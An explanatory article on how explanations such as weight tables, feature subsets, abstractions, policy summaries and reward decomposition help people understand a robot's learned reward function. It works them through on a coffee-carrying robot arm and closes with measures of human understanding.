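# How well different explanations convey a robot's reward function to people

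## Why a robot's reward function needs explaining

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state or behaviour of a robot. The robot's software searches for the behaviour with the largest total, so the rule largely determines what the robot does. Engineers can write the rule by hand, but a robot can also learn it from people who demonstrate a task or choose between examples. In that case, nobody has written or read the rule. Reward explanation is the part of explainable artificial intelligence (research on making AI systems understandable to their users) that helps people understand reward functions. Its techniques range from listing all the numbers in the rule to showing a few well-chosen clips of the robot at work. Researchers compare them mostly by testing how well people understand the rule and how much effort it takes them.

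### A robot, a cup of coffee and a laptop

A common example in this research is a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a table, past a laptop and a person. At any moment, the arm and its surroundings are in some *state*. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses a version of this task and describes the state with 19 numbers, which cover the position and rotation of the robot's hand and of the things and people around it. An *action* is a move the arm can make from a state, and a *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Following a policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, which in this example is one route of the cup across the table.

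People have opinions about a few measurable aspects of the behaviour, which the field calls *features*, but rarely about 19 coordinates. For the coffee task, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses four that matter: the hand's horizontal distance to the laptop, its horizontal distance to the person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. A feature's definition can include design choices that its name doesn't reveal. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the laptop feature ignores height, so that the arm avoids passing over the laptop even from far above, and the feature for the person counts closeness in front of them more heavily than closeness at their side. A user who reads only the words "distance to laptop" on a screen would probably not guess either choice.

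Each feature gets a *weight*, a number for how much it adds to or takes from the reward. The usual rule multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Here s is the state, φ(s) is the list of its k feature values and w is the list of weights. The reward of a trajectory is the sum of the rewards of its states.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the rule. The weights are 0.6 for an upright cup, 0.5 for each metre from the laptop, 0.4 for each metre from the person and −0.2 for each metre above the table. With the cup upright (a value of 1), 0.2 metres from the laptop, 0.6 metres from the person and 0.3 metres up, the reward is 0.60 + 0.10 + 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.88. If the arm shifts 0.3 metres away from the laptop and towards the person, the reward rises to 0.91, so the robot moves closer to the person to keep the cup away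 from the laptop. If the weights for laptop and person are swapped, the first position has the higher reward, 0.92 against 0.89. The two weights differ by only 0.1, but which one is larger determines which position the robot chooses. An onlooker sees the arm come rather close but can't see the weights.

Weights are meaningful only relative to each other. Doubling all four doubles every route's total but doesn't change how the routes rank, so a person learns little from "0.5 for the laptop" without knowing the other three weights.

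*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) studies short tests of whether a robot's reward matches a person's. Its biggest assumption, according to the paper, is that the reward is a linear function of features and that people and robots use the same features. An explanation that lists features and weights also relies on this assumption.

### Learning the rule from people

Choosing good weights by hand is hard. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that an optimising robot can exploit a reward function in ways its designer never wanted. They present *inverse reinforcement learning* as one alternative to setting the weights by hand. It looks for a reward function that would account for a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns high reward under a given reward function.

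To do this, the software needs a model of how people act. A common model assumes that the person is roughly rational, meaning that the probability of them demonstrating a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward. They are then much more likely to demonstrate a good trajectory than a bad one, but can still make mistakes. The software adjusts the weights to make the demonstrations it has received as probable as it can.

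Preferences work similarly. The robot shows two trajectories, A and B, and the person picks one. Under the standard model, the person picks A with probability exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)). If the rewards are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they pick it about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Choosing takes far less effort than steering a robot arm, but each choice gives the robot very little information, at most one bit, as Hwang and colleagues point out.

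### How a wrong reward escapes notice

The same behaviour fits many reward functions. Suppose a person guides the arm along a curve that bends away from the laptop and towards themselves. They may want to keep the laptop safe, the coffee within reach, or both, or they may just like curved paths. Hwang and colleagues use five features, and a user may want more of each, want less of it, or not care. This gives 242 different preferences, without counting differences in the size of the weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a reward function that gives everything the same number is consistent with the demonstrations because it makes no behaviour better than any other.

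Human attention makes this worse. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) opens with a person demonstrating the coffee task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions. The person also cares about the laptop but can't control everything at once, so the cup's distance from it varies between demonstrations. In the model the paper uses, a feature affects the demonstrations only through the product of its weight and the attention the person paid to it. When attention is zero, the product is zero, and every possible weight fits the data equally well. The robot therefore can't tell whether the person didn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it. Once deployed, it keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop.

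Ordinary testing can fail badly to expose such errors. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of reward functions trained in simulation on more than 52,000 pairwise preferences. For a robot that feeds a patient, the learned reward picked the better trajectory in 97.6% of fresh comparisons, but a robot trained on that reward succeeded in only 60% of attempts, against 99% for a robot trained on the true one. In nearly all the training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward relied on the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth instead of the distance. It therefore gave a higher score to a spoon beyond the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon behind the patient's head. This behaviour scored more than twice as high as competent feeding, so the rising score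 would have wrongly reassured an engineer.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a subtler version with Robometer, a recent reward model that scores camera images of a robot. The task was to open the middle one of several drawers. In simulation, Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but it ranked a success above the opening of a *wrong* drawer only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. After training on this reward, a real robot arm opened the right drawer in 17.5% of 120 trials, up from 10.8%, but it opened a wrong one in 24.2%, up from 8.3%. The reward model looked accurate and the success rate went up, so both routine checks had passed.

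Robometer is a neural network that works from images and has no short table of weights to print, so the simplest explanations do not apply to it directly. The feeding robot is a more encouraging case for explanation. Tien and colleagues found its fault only after examining which inputs raised or lowered the learned reward, which in effect meant explaining the reward function to themselves.

### Teach, show, correct

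*Value alignment* is the problem of getting a robot's objective to match what a person wants. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) treats it as a two-player game in which the human and the robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Much of the work on reward learning focuses on how the robot learns from the person. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT argued that the robot should also explain what it has learned, because people who can see the gaps will teach it faster and better. They later named this two-way exchange in *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023).

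Teaching a robot is a repeated process. In each round, the person demonstrates, chooses or corrects, and the robot's software updates its estimate of the weights. The robot then presents that estimate in a form the person can understand. The person compares it with what they want and aims the next round of teaching at the difference. If the coffee robot's display shows a weight near zero for the laptop, the owner knows to demonstrate a few routes that stay well away from it. Without the display, the owner might repeat what the robot has already learned or stop teaching too early.

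Merker and colleagues built a limited version of this loop. Their robot looks for features that vary a lot across the demonstrations, then produces a message such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. The message identifies the uncertain features but gives no weights, so the person learns which parts of the robot's estimate are uncertain but nothing about the rest.

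The loop involves two inferences, and either can go wrong. The software infers the person's reward function from their behaviour, and the person infers the software's estimate from the explanation. If a teacher wrongly believes that the robot has learned about the laptop, they have no reason to mention it again.

Teaching is only one use for an explanation. An inspector may want to check a reward function before the robot is switched on, which requires seeing its features and weights and noticing any that are missing. A colleague reaching across the table wants to predict which way the arm will move, and could do so without seeing the weights. The owner has to decide when to rely on the robot, for instance whether to leave it unsupervised near an expensive laptop. An explanation can serve one of these people well and be nearly useless to another, which is a reason to be wary of naming one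 explanation the best based on a single test.

### What a person can take in

Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, describes the human half of the loop in terms of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) adopts Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. With the coffee robot, a person perceives that the arm has swung to the left, comprehends that it did so because the laptop has more weight in the reward function than they do, and projects that the robot will favor the laptop again tomorrow when it is on the other side. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable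 AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) sorts explanations by these levels, according to what the user needs to know. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls situation awareness critical both for working with an AI system and for overseeing it.

A full table of weights mainly helps with comprehension. Projection takes further work, because the reader must figure out which route earns the highest reward under those weights. A person who knows every weight exactly can still guess wrong about where the arm will go. Merker and colleagues' simulated trajectories have 21 points each, so with four features a single route has 84 values, and the robot's software compares a great many routes.

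*Trust in automation* is an attitude towards a machine that changes with experience. *Enhancing Trust in Human AI Collaboration* lists three sources of this trust: how well the system performs, how understandable its process is, and how well its purpose fits the operator's goals. An explanation of the reward function is most relevant to the last two. Reliance is behaviour based on trust, such as leaving the room while the arm works. *Trust calibration* is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable it is. Calibration is poor when a person hovers over the stop button of a faultless robot or walks away from one that hits the laptop one time in ten.

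If the learned reward is wrong, a good explanation should make people rely on the robot less, so more trust is not a good result in itself. Sanneman and Shah therefore want explanations to calibrate trust. In a policy statement, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body, similarly includes knowing when to trust an AI system's outputs, understanding the system's deficiencies and being able to override it among the essentials of safe use.

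Users are usually busy with something else when they have to take in this information. *Mental workload* is the relation between the mental resources a task demands and those the person has available. The same table of weights can therefore be easy for an engineer at a desk and impossible for a nurse in the middle of a shift. In the multiple resource model, a widely used account, people have separate pools of mental capacity, divided partly by whether information is seen or heard. If this is right, a user who has to watch the robot's arm may cope better with a spoken explanation than with more text.

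Even a complete explanation can fail. Sanneman and colleagues warn that a person given too much information may process only part of it, or none, and may miss the part that matters. A user who remembers three weights out of eight may have missed the one for the laptop. If the designer shortens the explanation, they may cut that same weight. Sanneman (2023), in a doctoral thesis also called *Transparent Value Alignment*, ran a series of experiments that varied the number of features, robots and simultaneous tasks. Together, the results suggested a trade-off between giving people direct, complete information about the reward and keeping their workload down.

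The trade-off does not always hold, though. In earlier experiments on explainable AI surveyed by Sanneman and colleagues, explanations sometimes raised workload, sometimes lowered it, and sometimes made little difference. The explanations that lowered workload gave people easier access to critical information, while those that raised it gave them more to process.

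## The explanation techniques, worked on one example

People can learn about a reward function from the function itself or from the behaviour it produces. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* divides explanation techniques the same way. Techniques in *feature space* present the function's features and weights. Direct reward explanation shows all of them, a feature subset shows only a few, and a reward abstraction merges them into a smaller set. Techniques in *policy space* present the robot's decisions, using methods such as demonstrated trajectories, policy summaries (short selections of informative moments) and reward decomposition, which splits the expected reward of an action into parts. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) later tested a broad range of explanation techniques on people.

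### Three routes across the table

Suppose the coffee robot has learned a reward function with six features. Each measures something the owner wants little of, so all six weights are negative. The robot can take one of three routes. The table gives invented totals for each feature along each route, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Weight | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the person | −8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
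| Closeness to the laptop | −6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tilt of the cup | −5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Jerk | −3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Height | −1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Length of the path | −1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **Reward** | | **−7.1** | **−5.0** | **−8.5** |

Jerk measures how abruptly the arm's acceleration changes. Route A goes straight over the laptop. Route C avoids the laptop but passes right in front of the person. Route B goes around both, which makes it longer and a little less steady. It still has the highest reward, so the robot takes it.

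### Showing the whole rule

Direct reward explanation is the easiest technique to produce. The software reads out the learned weights, an engineer gives each feature a name that users will understand, and the screen shows the complete formula:

```
R = −8 × closeness to the person
    −6 × closeness to the laptop
    −5 × tilt of the cup
    −3 × jerk
    −1 × height
    −1 × length of the path
```

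With this list, a reader can score any route whose feature totals they know. For route A, the six products are −0.8, −4.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.5, which add up to −7.1. Without doing any arithmetic, the owner can see that the person has a larger penalty than the laptop, and may notice that something is missing from the formula, such as the edge of the table.

Predicting the robot's choice takes far more work. For A, B and C alone, the reader has to estimate 18 feature totals and multiply each by its weight. A reader in a hurry will probably guess from the largest weights.

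That shortcut can fail, because behaviour also depends on how much of each feature there is to collect. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained a Pac-Man program that earned 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. It still concentrated on ordinary pills, because the maze is full of them. Weights also depend on the units used. If an engineer measured the path in centimetres instead of metres, the weight for length would shrink to a hundredth of its size, but the robot would behave exactly as before.

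Direct explanation doesn't work for a neural network such as Robometer, which has no list of named features and weights. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) point out that a weighted sum can represent any reward function if its features can be as complex as necessary. For example, if tilt matters only above the laptop, an engineer can define a feature called "tilt above the laptop" and give it a weight, but this hides the complexity in the feature's definition.

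### Showing part of the rule

For a feature subset, the software sorts the features by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top few. With two features, the coffee robot's formula becomes:

R₂ = −8 × closeness to the person − 6 × closeness to the laptop

Routes A, B and C now score −5.6, −2.2 and −7.0. The order is the same as before, and the reader has a third of the arithmetic to do. But if the robot follows route B while tipping the cup, so that the total for tilt is 0.9 instead of 0.2, the full reward drops from −5.0 to −8.5, as bad as route C, while the two-feature score stays at −2.2. A person who has seen only the subset cannot know that the reward function penalises tilt.

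Sorting by weight may not be the best way to choose features. On route B, path length has a weight of only −1 but lowers the robot's reward by 0.9, more than the laptop, which lowers it by 0.6. If the software picked the two features that lower the reward most on this route, it would show the person and the cup's tilt and leave out the laptop.

*State2Explanation*, by Das, Chernova and Kim, describes a method that explains a program's actions in a moon-landing game, choosing which reasons to give for each decision. Firing the left engine, for example, might bring the lander closer to the centre, slow it down and reduce its tilt. If position and tilt need correcting immediately but speed doesn't, the explanation mentions only position and tilt. This takes more preparation than sorting a list of weights, because experts have to study the trained program and decide when each problem becomes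 urgent.

Subsets work badly when the weights are similar. In the coffee example, the top two weights make up 14 of the 24 penalty points. If all six penalties were equal, any two would make up only a third, and there would be no good reason to pick one pair over another.

### Simplifying the rule

A reward abstraction keeps every feature but merges some of them. An engineer sorts the features into groups, gives each group a single weight, such as the mean of its members' weights, and adds up the members' totals. The coffee robot's six features form three natural pairs:

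R₃ = −7 × crowding (person + laptop) − 4 × unsteadiness (tilt + jerk) − 1 × detour (height + length)

Route A has group totals of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7, so its score is −6.3 − 0.8 − 0.7 = −7.8. Route B has totals of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 and scores −4.9. The abstraction therefore ranks B above A, as the full formula does. It also handles the tipped cup much better than the two-feature subset, because the extra tilt lowers B's score by 2.8.

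The abstraction fails on route C, which has the same group totals as A (0.9, 0.2 and 0.7) and so the same score, −7.8. Under the full formula, C scores 1.4 lower than A because it crowds the person instead of the laptop, and the abstraction merges those two features. Someone who relies on the abstraction can't tell which of the two the robot would crowd if it had to choose.

Subtracting the full formula from the abstract one gives the error for any route:

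R₃ − R = (person − laptop) + (tilt − jerk)

Each name here stands for the route's total for that feature. The error is −0.7 for A, +0.1 for B and +0.7 for C. Height and length don't appear in the error because they have the same weight, so merging them loses nothing. Merging is also harmless when a route has equal amounts of the merged features. But it can make the explanation badly misleading when the weights have opposite signs. If the robot gained 6 for being near a coaster and lost 6 for being near the laptop, a group containing both would have a weight of zero, and both would disappear from the explanation.

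Other groupings might be more accurate. An engineer could keep the person feature in its own group at −8, pair the laptop with tilt at −5.5, and group the other three features at about −1.7. Routes A, B and C would then score about −7.1, −5.6 and −8.8, in the right order and fairly close to the real rewards. But a group like "closeness to the laptop and tilt of the cup" is awkward to explain.

Das and colleagues suggest that a group makes sense to people if its concept comes from human knowledge of the task, relates to the goal and applies in many situations. In chess, "king safety" meets these conditions, while the fact that a knight is on a certain square does not. They also merge explanations over time. If the lander alternates between its left and right engines for four steps to correct its tilt, one sentence can cover all four. Merging explanations could suit a robot arm, which makes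 many small movements that mean little on their own.

The right groups also depend on who is reading. A technician tuning the motors needs jerk as a separate feature, but the person at the table probably doesn't. Sanneman concluded from experiments that designers must fit abstractions to the domain, the context and the user. Sanneman and colleagues have software that generates the groups, so engineers don't have to form them by hand.

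### Showing what the robot does

According to Huang and colleagues, a person understands a robot's reward function if they have a feel for the trade-offs behind its behaviour, even if they cannot write down the equation. They can get this feel by watching the robot.

A demonstrated trajectory is simple to produce. An engineer sets up the table, the robot's software finds the route with the highest reward, and the robot follows it or a screen shows it as an animation. The viewer sees the cup travel along route B. If they realise that route A was also possible, they can conclude that B's reward is at least as high as A's.

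This conclusion puts a limit on the weights. Let p be the size of each penalty, so that p(laptop) = 6. Compared with A, route B has 0.7 less closeness to the laptop, 0.4 more length and 0.1 more of each of the other four features. The robot's choice therefore reveals that:

7 p(laptop) ≥ p(person) + p(tilt) + p(jerk) + p(height) + 4 p(length)

With the real penalties, the left side is 42 and the right side is 21. The inequality holds by such a wide margin that, even if the viewer knew the other five penalties, the one for the person could be anything from 0 to 29. The viewer learns that the laptop matters, but not whether the person matters more, less or not at all.

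This is inverse reinforcement learning with the roles reversed, since the person infers the robot's reward from its behaviour. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn every demonstration into inequalities of this kind. In one of their tasks, a robot on a grid gains 26 for delivering a package, loses 3 for entering mud and loses 1 for every action. One demonstration takes ten actions, including a two-action detour around mud. A viewer who knows that each action loses 1 can infer that a delivery gains at least 10 and that entering mud loses at least 2. Both bounds are correct, but the first is far below the real value of 26.

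Real viewers will often learn less than the inequalities allow. They have to imagine route A, because the robot never takes it. Also showing the rejected route, called a *counterfactual trajectory*, would remove this step. Viewers also have to know what the features are. Lee and colleagues assume that they do, as do Huang and colleagues. Someone who has never thought about jerk is unlikely to work out its weight from a smooth movement.

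Viewers are also imprecise. Huang and colleagues doubt that people can, like an exact reasoner, rule out every set of weights under which the observed route isn't the best, since the best route and a slightly worse one look almost the same. They model viewers who keep a set of weights if its best route is close enough to the one they saw, or who find it less plausible the further apart the two routes are. "Close" can mean a similar reward, a similar path through space or the same general strategy. By the last measure, two routes that both go around the laptop count as identical, even if one passes it at twice the distance.

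A demonstration reveals nothing about a trade-off that doesn't arise in it. A self-driving car alone on a highway stays in its lane at the speed limit, no matter how its reward function balances speed against distance from other cars. Similarly, the coffee robot's route across an empty table wouldn't depend on the weight for the laptop. Demonstrations are also hard to interpret if the robot's software is bad at finding the best route, because viewers may mistake its errors for preferences.

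### Choosing the moments worth showing

Watching a robot for longer would help in principle, but most of the footage is dull. *HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. People may stop paying attention before anything informative happens. A policy summary is meant to avoid this by showing only selected moments.

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm finds them using *Q-values*, which many reinforcement learning programs already compute. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. It often includes a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If the coffee robot's first move commits it to a whole route, with no discount and no randomness, the Q-values of its three possible first moves are the rewards of the routes: −7.1, −5.0 and −8.5.

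The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

At the start, the importance is −5.0 − (−8.5) = 3.5. Later, when the arm has passed both the person and the laptop, it might choose between two moves with Q-values of −0.4 and −0.5. The importance is then only 0.1, since the choice hardly matters.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the robot in simulation and calculates the importance of every state it reaches. It first fills the summary with a set number of clips. After that, a new state replaces the least important one in the summary only if it is more important. Each clip includes the moments before and after the important state so that viewers can follow what is happening, and a minimum gap keeps the clips from overlapping. For a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 states each.

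The most important states may all look alike. If five clips all showed the coffee robot at the same starting position, four would be redundant. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary instead of the least important one. This lets less important states stay in the summary if they show something different. *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises policies in text, still uses HIGHLIGHTS summaries as the baseline in its user study.

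Amir and Amir acknowledge two weaknesses of importance. First, it depends on the worst possible action, even if the robot would never take it. An arm holding a cup can fling it across the room at almost any time, so nearly every state could look important. Second, importance is calculated from the robot's own Q-values. Suppose the coffee robot has wrongly learned a weight of zero for the laptop. Nobody is at the table, and the robot has two routes that differ only in how close they come to the laptop. Both have the same Q-value, so the importance is zero, and the clip that would have exposed the error is left out.

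*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) offers two alternatives to comparing the best action with the worst. One compares the best Q-value with the average Q-value, which gives about 1.9 for the coffee robot's starting position. The other uses the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices over the actions. If the policy strongly favours a few actions, the state is probably critical. Entropy works directly with continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, whereas the average requires the software to divide them into separate actions first. However, ordinary training can produce a policy that always picks the same action in each state, which makes every state look critical. To avoid this, the robot has to learn through a method that encourages random behaviour wherever the choice doesn't matter. Even with such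 a method, Huang and colleagues found Q-values more reliable in practice.

They also interpret missing clips differently. If a self-driving car's summary contains no red lights, they argue, a passenger should conclude that the car may not treat them as critical and should refuse to ride in it. The omission is then useful evidence, but only to a viewer who knows what should be there and notices that it is missing.

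A subtler problem is that a state can be important without revealing much about the weights. Put a vase in the way of route B, and the robot has to choose between A and C. It takes A. The importance of this state is −7.1 − (−8.5) = 1.4, less than half that of the open table, so HIGHLIGHTS would rather show the open table. But A and C differ only in their closeness to the person and the laptop, so choosing A reveals that:

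p(person) ≥ p(laptop)

When it must choose, the robot passes over the laptop rather than crowd the person. Viewers can't infer this from the open table, however many times they watch it, because route B lets the robot avoid the choice. A summary meant to convey the reward function therefore needs a different selection rule from one meant to show how well the robot handles risky moments.

*Machine teaching* provides such a rule. It uses a model of how the viewer learns to find the examples that would teach them the most. Huang and colleagues' 2017 method goes through possible environments and picks the one that most increases the modelled viewer's belief in the correct weights. It then adds examples one at a time, up to ten, and stops early if no other example would help.

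Lee and colleagues start from an existing algorithm that collects the inequalities implied by a robot's possible demonstrations and discards the redundant ones. It then repeatedly selects the demonstration that covers the most remaining inequalities until all are covered. In their delivery task, it chooses from 25,600 demonstrations. A perfect reasoner would need only the few it selects, but people tend to find those the hardest to interpret because they show choices where an alternative was almost as good. Lee and colleagues therefore put easier demonstrations first. They also keep successive scenes as similar as possible, so that if one new patch of mud makes the robot take a detour, the viewer can see what caused it.

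These methods need an explicit list of features and weights, and a reasonable guess about how people learn. HIGHLIGHTS needs only the robot's policy and its Q-values, so engineers can use it even when nobody can write the reward as a short formula. It is less suited to comparing two robots. As *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out, two programs of very different ability may act alike in their most important states, so their summaries will look similar. If they act differently elsewhere, separate summaries may never show both programs in the same situation.

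### Splitting the reward of an action

Reward decomposition explains why the robot prefers one action to another. It belongs to policy space because it attaches numbers to actions instead of features. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, split the Q-value into a sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c is one component of the reward, such as the penalty for the laptop, and the sum runs over all components. Q_c(s, a) is the expected future reward from that component alone if the robot takes action a and then follows its policy.

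An engineer has to prepare for this before training. They divide the reward into components that people can understand, and the simulator reports a separate number for each one instead of a single total. The software learns a separate Q-value for each component but chooses the action with the highest sum. When a user asks why the robot prefers one action to another, the software subtracts the Q-values component by component and shows the differences as bars. For routes B and A, the result is:

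| Component | Q_c for B | Q_c for A | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | −1.6 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Laptop | −0.6 | −4.8 | +4.2 |
| Tilt | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jerk | −0.6 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Height | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Length | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| **Total** | **−5.0** | **−7.1** | **+2.1** |

Route B is worse than Route A in five of six respects, but the laptop outweighs all five. Neither a demonstration nor a list of weights shows this as clearly.

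When there are many components, the bars can be hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Route B's disadvantages add up to 2.1, and the laptop advantage of 4.2 outweighs them on its own. The explanation also includes the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why none of those advantages could be left out. One is enough here, and the rule is to choose the largest, which is the person. This leaves two of the six bars, and the explanation is that the robot takes route B because it stays away from the laptop, even though it comes slightly closer to the person.

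The person has a larger weight than the laptop, but the laptop's bar is about five times as long as the person's, so a reader could easily conclude from those two bars that the laptop matters far more. Each bar is a weight multiplied by a difference in amount, and routes A and B differ by 0.7 in closeness to the laptop but only by 0.1 in closeness to the person. When the robot chooses A over C, the person's bar is +5.6 and the laptop's is −4.2. Both amounts differ by 0.7, so these bars do reflect the weights. A reader can tell the two cases apart only if the display also shows the amounts.

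The bars can also be wrong because of how the software learned them. An earlier method, Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), trains each component as if it alone would control the robot's later decisions. Just before the coffee robot has to pick a route, the component for the person would be based on route A, where its penalty is only 0.8, while the component for the laptop would be based on B or C, where its penalty is 0.6. With every component based on its own best route, the bars would add up to −2.9, a total that no real route can reach because the best one has a reward of −5.0.

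Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this error in a small grid world with treasure and gold. A program trained with HRA stood directly below the treasure and kept walking into a wall. Its component values showed that it expected to collect the gold later and still get the treasure. Their method avoids the problem by finding the action with the highest *overall* value in the next state, then updating every component on the assumption that the program will take that action. They proved that, for problems small enough to store all values in a table, this method learns an optimal policy and the correct component values. Septon and colleagues nevertheless used HRA for their explanations. They first checked, in one of their two test environments, that it learned about as well as training without decomposition. Because that check measured only the program's performance, it doesn't establish that the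 bars are accurate.

Engineers can learn something new about the reward function from accurate bars. Juozapaitis and colleagues decomposed the reward in a moon-landing game whose reward included *shaping rewards*, extra points that guide learning, for instance by encouraging a low speed. They expected the penalty for crashing to dominate the program's decisions near the ground, but the shaping rewards for speed and distance dominated, and the real objective had hardly any influence.

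According to Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, most robotic tasks use a reward that only records success or failure, so it has no components to show. They therefore gave a robot arm separate rewards for the properties of the objects it picks up. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube with values of 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape over a red cube with values of 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube's advantage on colour outweighed the red cube's advantage on shape.

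They also explain whole actions, such as grasping a particular cube, instead of single movements. "Move left" would be ambiguous if several objects were on the left, because the robot could be heading for any of them. The coffee example likewise treats each route as one action. If each small movement were an action, the decomposition would have to explain hundreds of decisions, most of which wouldn't interest anyone.

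The original method relies on Q-learning, which compares a limited set of actions and doesn't suit every robot. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues) extends decomposition to *actor-critic* methods, which engineers often use for continuous movements. In these methods, one part of the software learns the policy and another estimates its value.

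Even with good reward bars, someone has to choose which of a robot's many decisions to explain. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS to pick the most important states and displayed the reward bars under each one. Because the bars differ from state to state, they used still images instead of the usual video clips. Viewers therefore saw the reasons for each decision but not the movement around it.

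## How understanding and workload are measured

To compare these techniques, researchers need to measure what people learn from an explanation. Earlier studies each used their own measure. According to *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, some had people predict a program's next action or pick its best route, while others asked how helpful or intelligent the robot seemed. Helpfulness ratings are easy to collect, but people can find an explanation helpful and still misunderstand the robot.

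Human factors researchers already had a validated method for measuring situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. They question people at several points during a task about what matters to it, such as altitude for a pilot. Sanneman and colleagues consider it an open question how to use this method to measure someone's understanding of something as abstract as a reward function.

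### Tests of reward understanding

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* proposes four tests. In *free response*, people describe in their own words how the robot makes decisions and how important each factor is. Researchers turn the answer into a set of features, F_H, and a set of pairwise comparisons of weights, W_H, such as "person > laptop". The robot's real reward function gives the corresponding sets F_R and W_R. The score is the overlap between the two:

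score = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_R ∪ W_R)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_R ∪ W_R)|

The score is the number of items that the person and the robot share, divided by the number that either of them has. Suppose a coffee robot has three features, and avoiding people matters more than avoiding the laptop, which matters more than the tilt of the cup. The three features and the three comparisons between them make six items. Its owner says that it avoids people and the laptop, but mostly people. That answer contains three items, all correct, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. If the owner also believes that the colour of the mug matters, the total rises to seven items and the score drops to 3/7, or about 0.43.

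Free-response answers depend on what people think to mention. An owner may know that the robot keeps the cup upright but find it too obvious to say. Someone also has to decide what a remark like "it's careful around people" implies about the weights. *Feature sub-selection* avoids most of these problems. People get a list of possible features, including some that the robot doesn't use, then select the relevant ones and give them relative weights. The formula is the same as for free response. But the list can prompt people to select features they would never have thought of themselves, such as jerk.

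The other two tests are about behaviour. In *preference elicitation*, people see several trajectories and pick the one they think earns the highest reward. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing will score about 0.5 if every question has two options.

In *best demonstration*, people produce the best route they can, given what they know about the reward function. The score depends on how much reward their route loses compared with the best one:

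BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / R(ξ*)

Here ξ* is the best route, ξ_H is the person's route, and R is the robot's real reward. The formula works if rewards are positive, but it gives worse routes higher scores when rewards are negative, as they are for the coffee robot. Its three routes have rewards of −5.0 (B), −7.1 (A) and −8.5 (C). A person who chooses B, the best route, scores 1, while choosing A scores 1 − 2.1/(−5.0) = 1.42 and choosing C scores 1.70.

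Sanneman and colleagues use a later version that divides by the gap between the best route and the worst one, ξ⁻:

BD = 1 − (R(ξ*) − R(ξ_H)) / (R(ξ*) − R(ξ⁻))

Now A scores 1 − 2.1/3.5 = 0.4, B scores 1 and C scores 0. Adding 10 to every route's reward leaves these scores unchanged, as it should, because the robot would behave the same way. Under the first formula, it would change A's score from 1.42 to 0.58.

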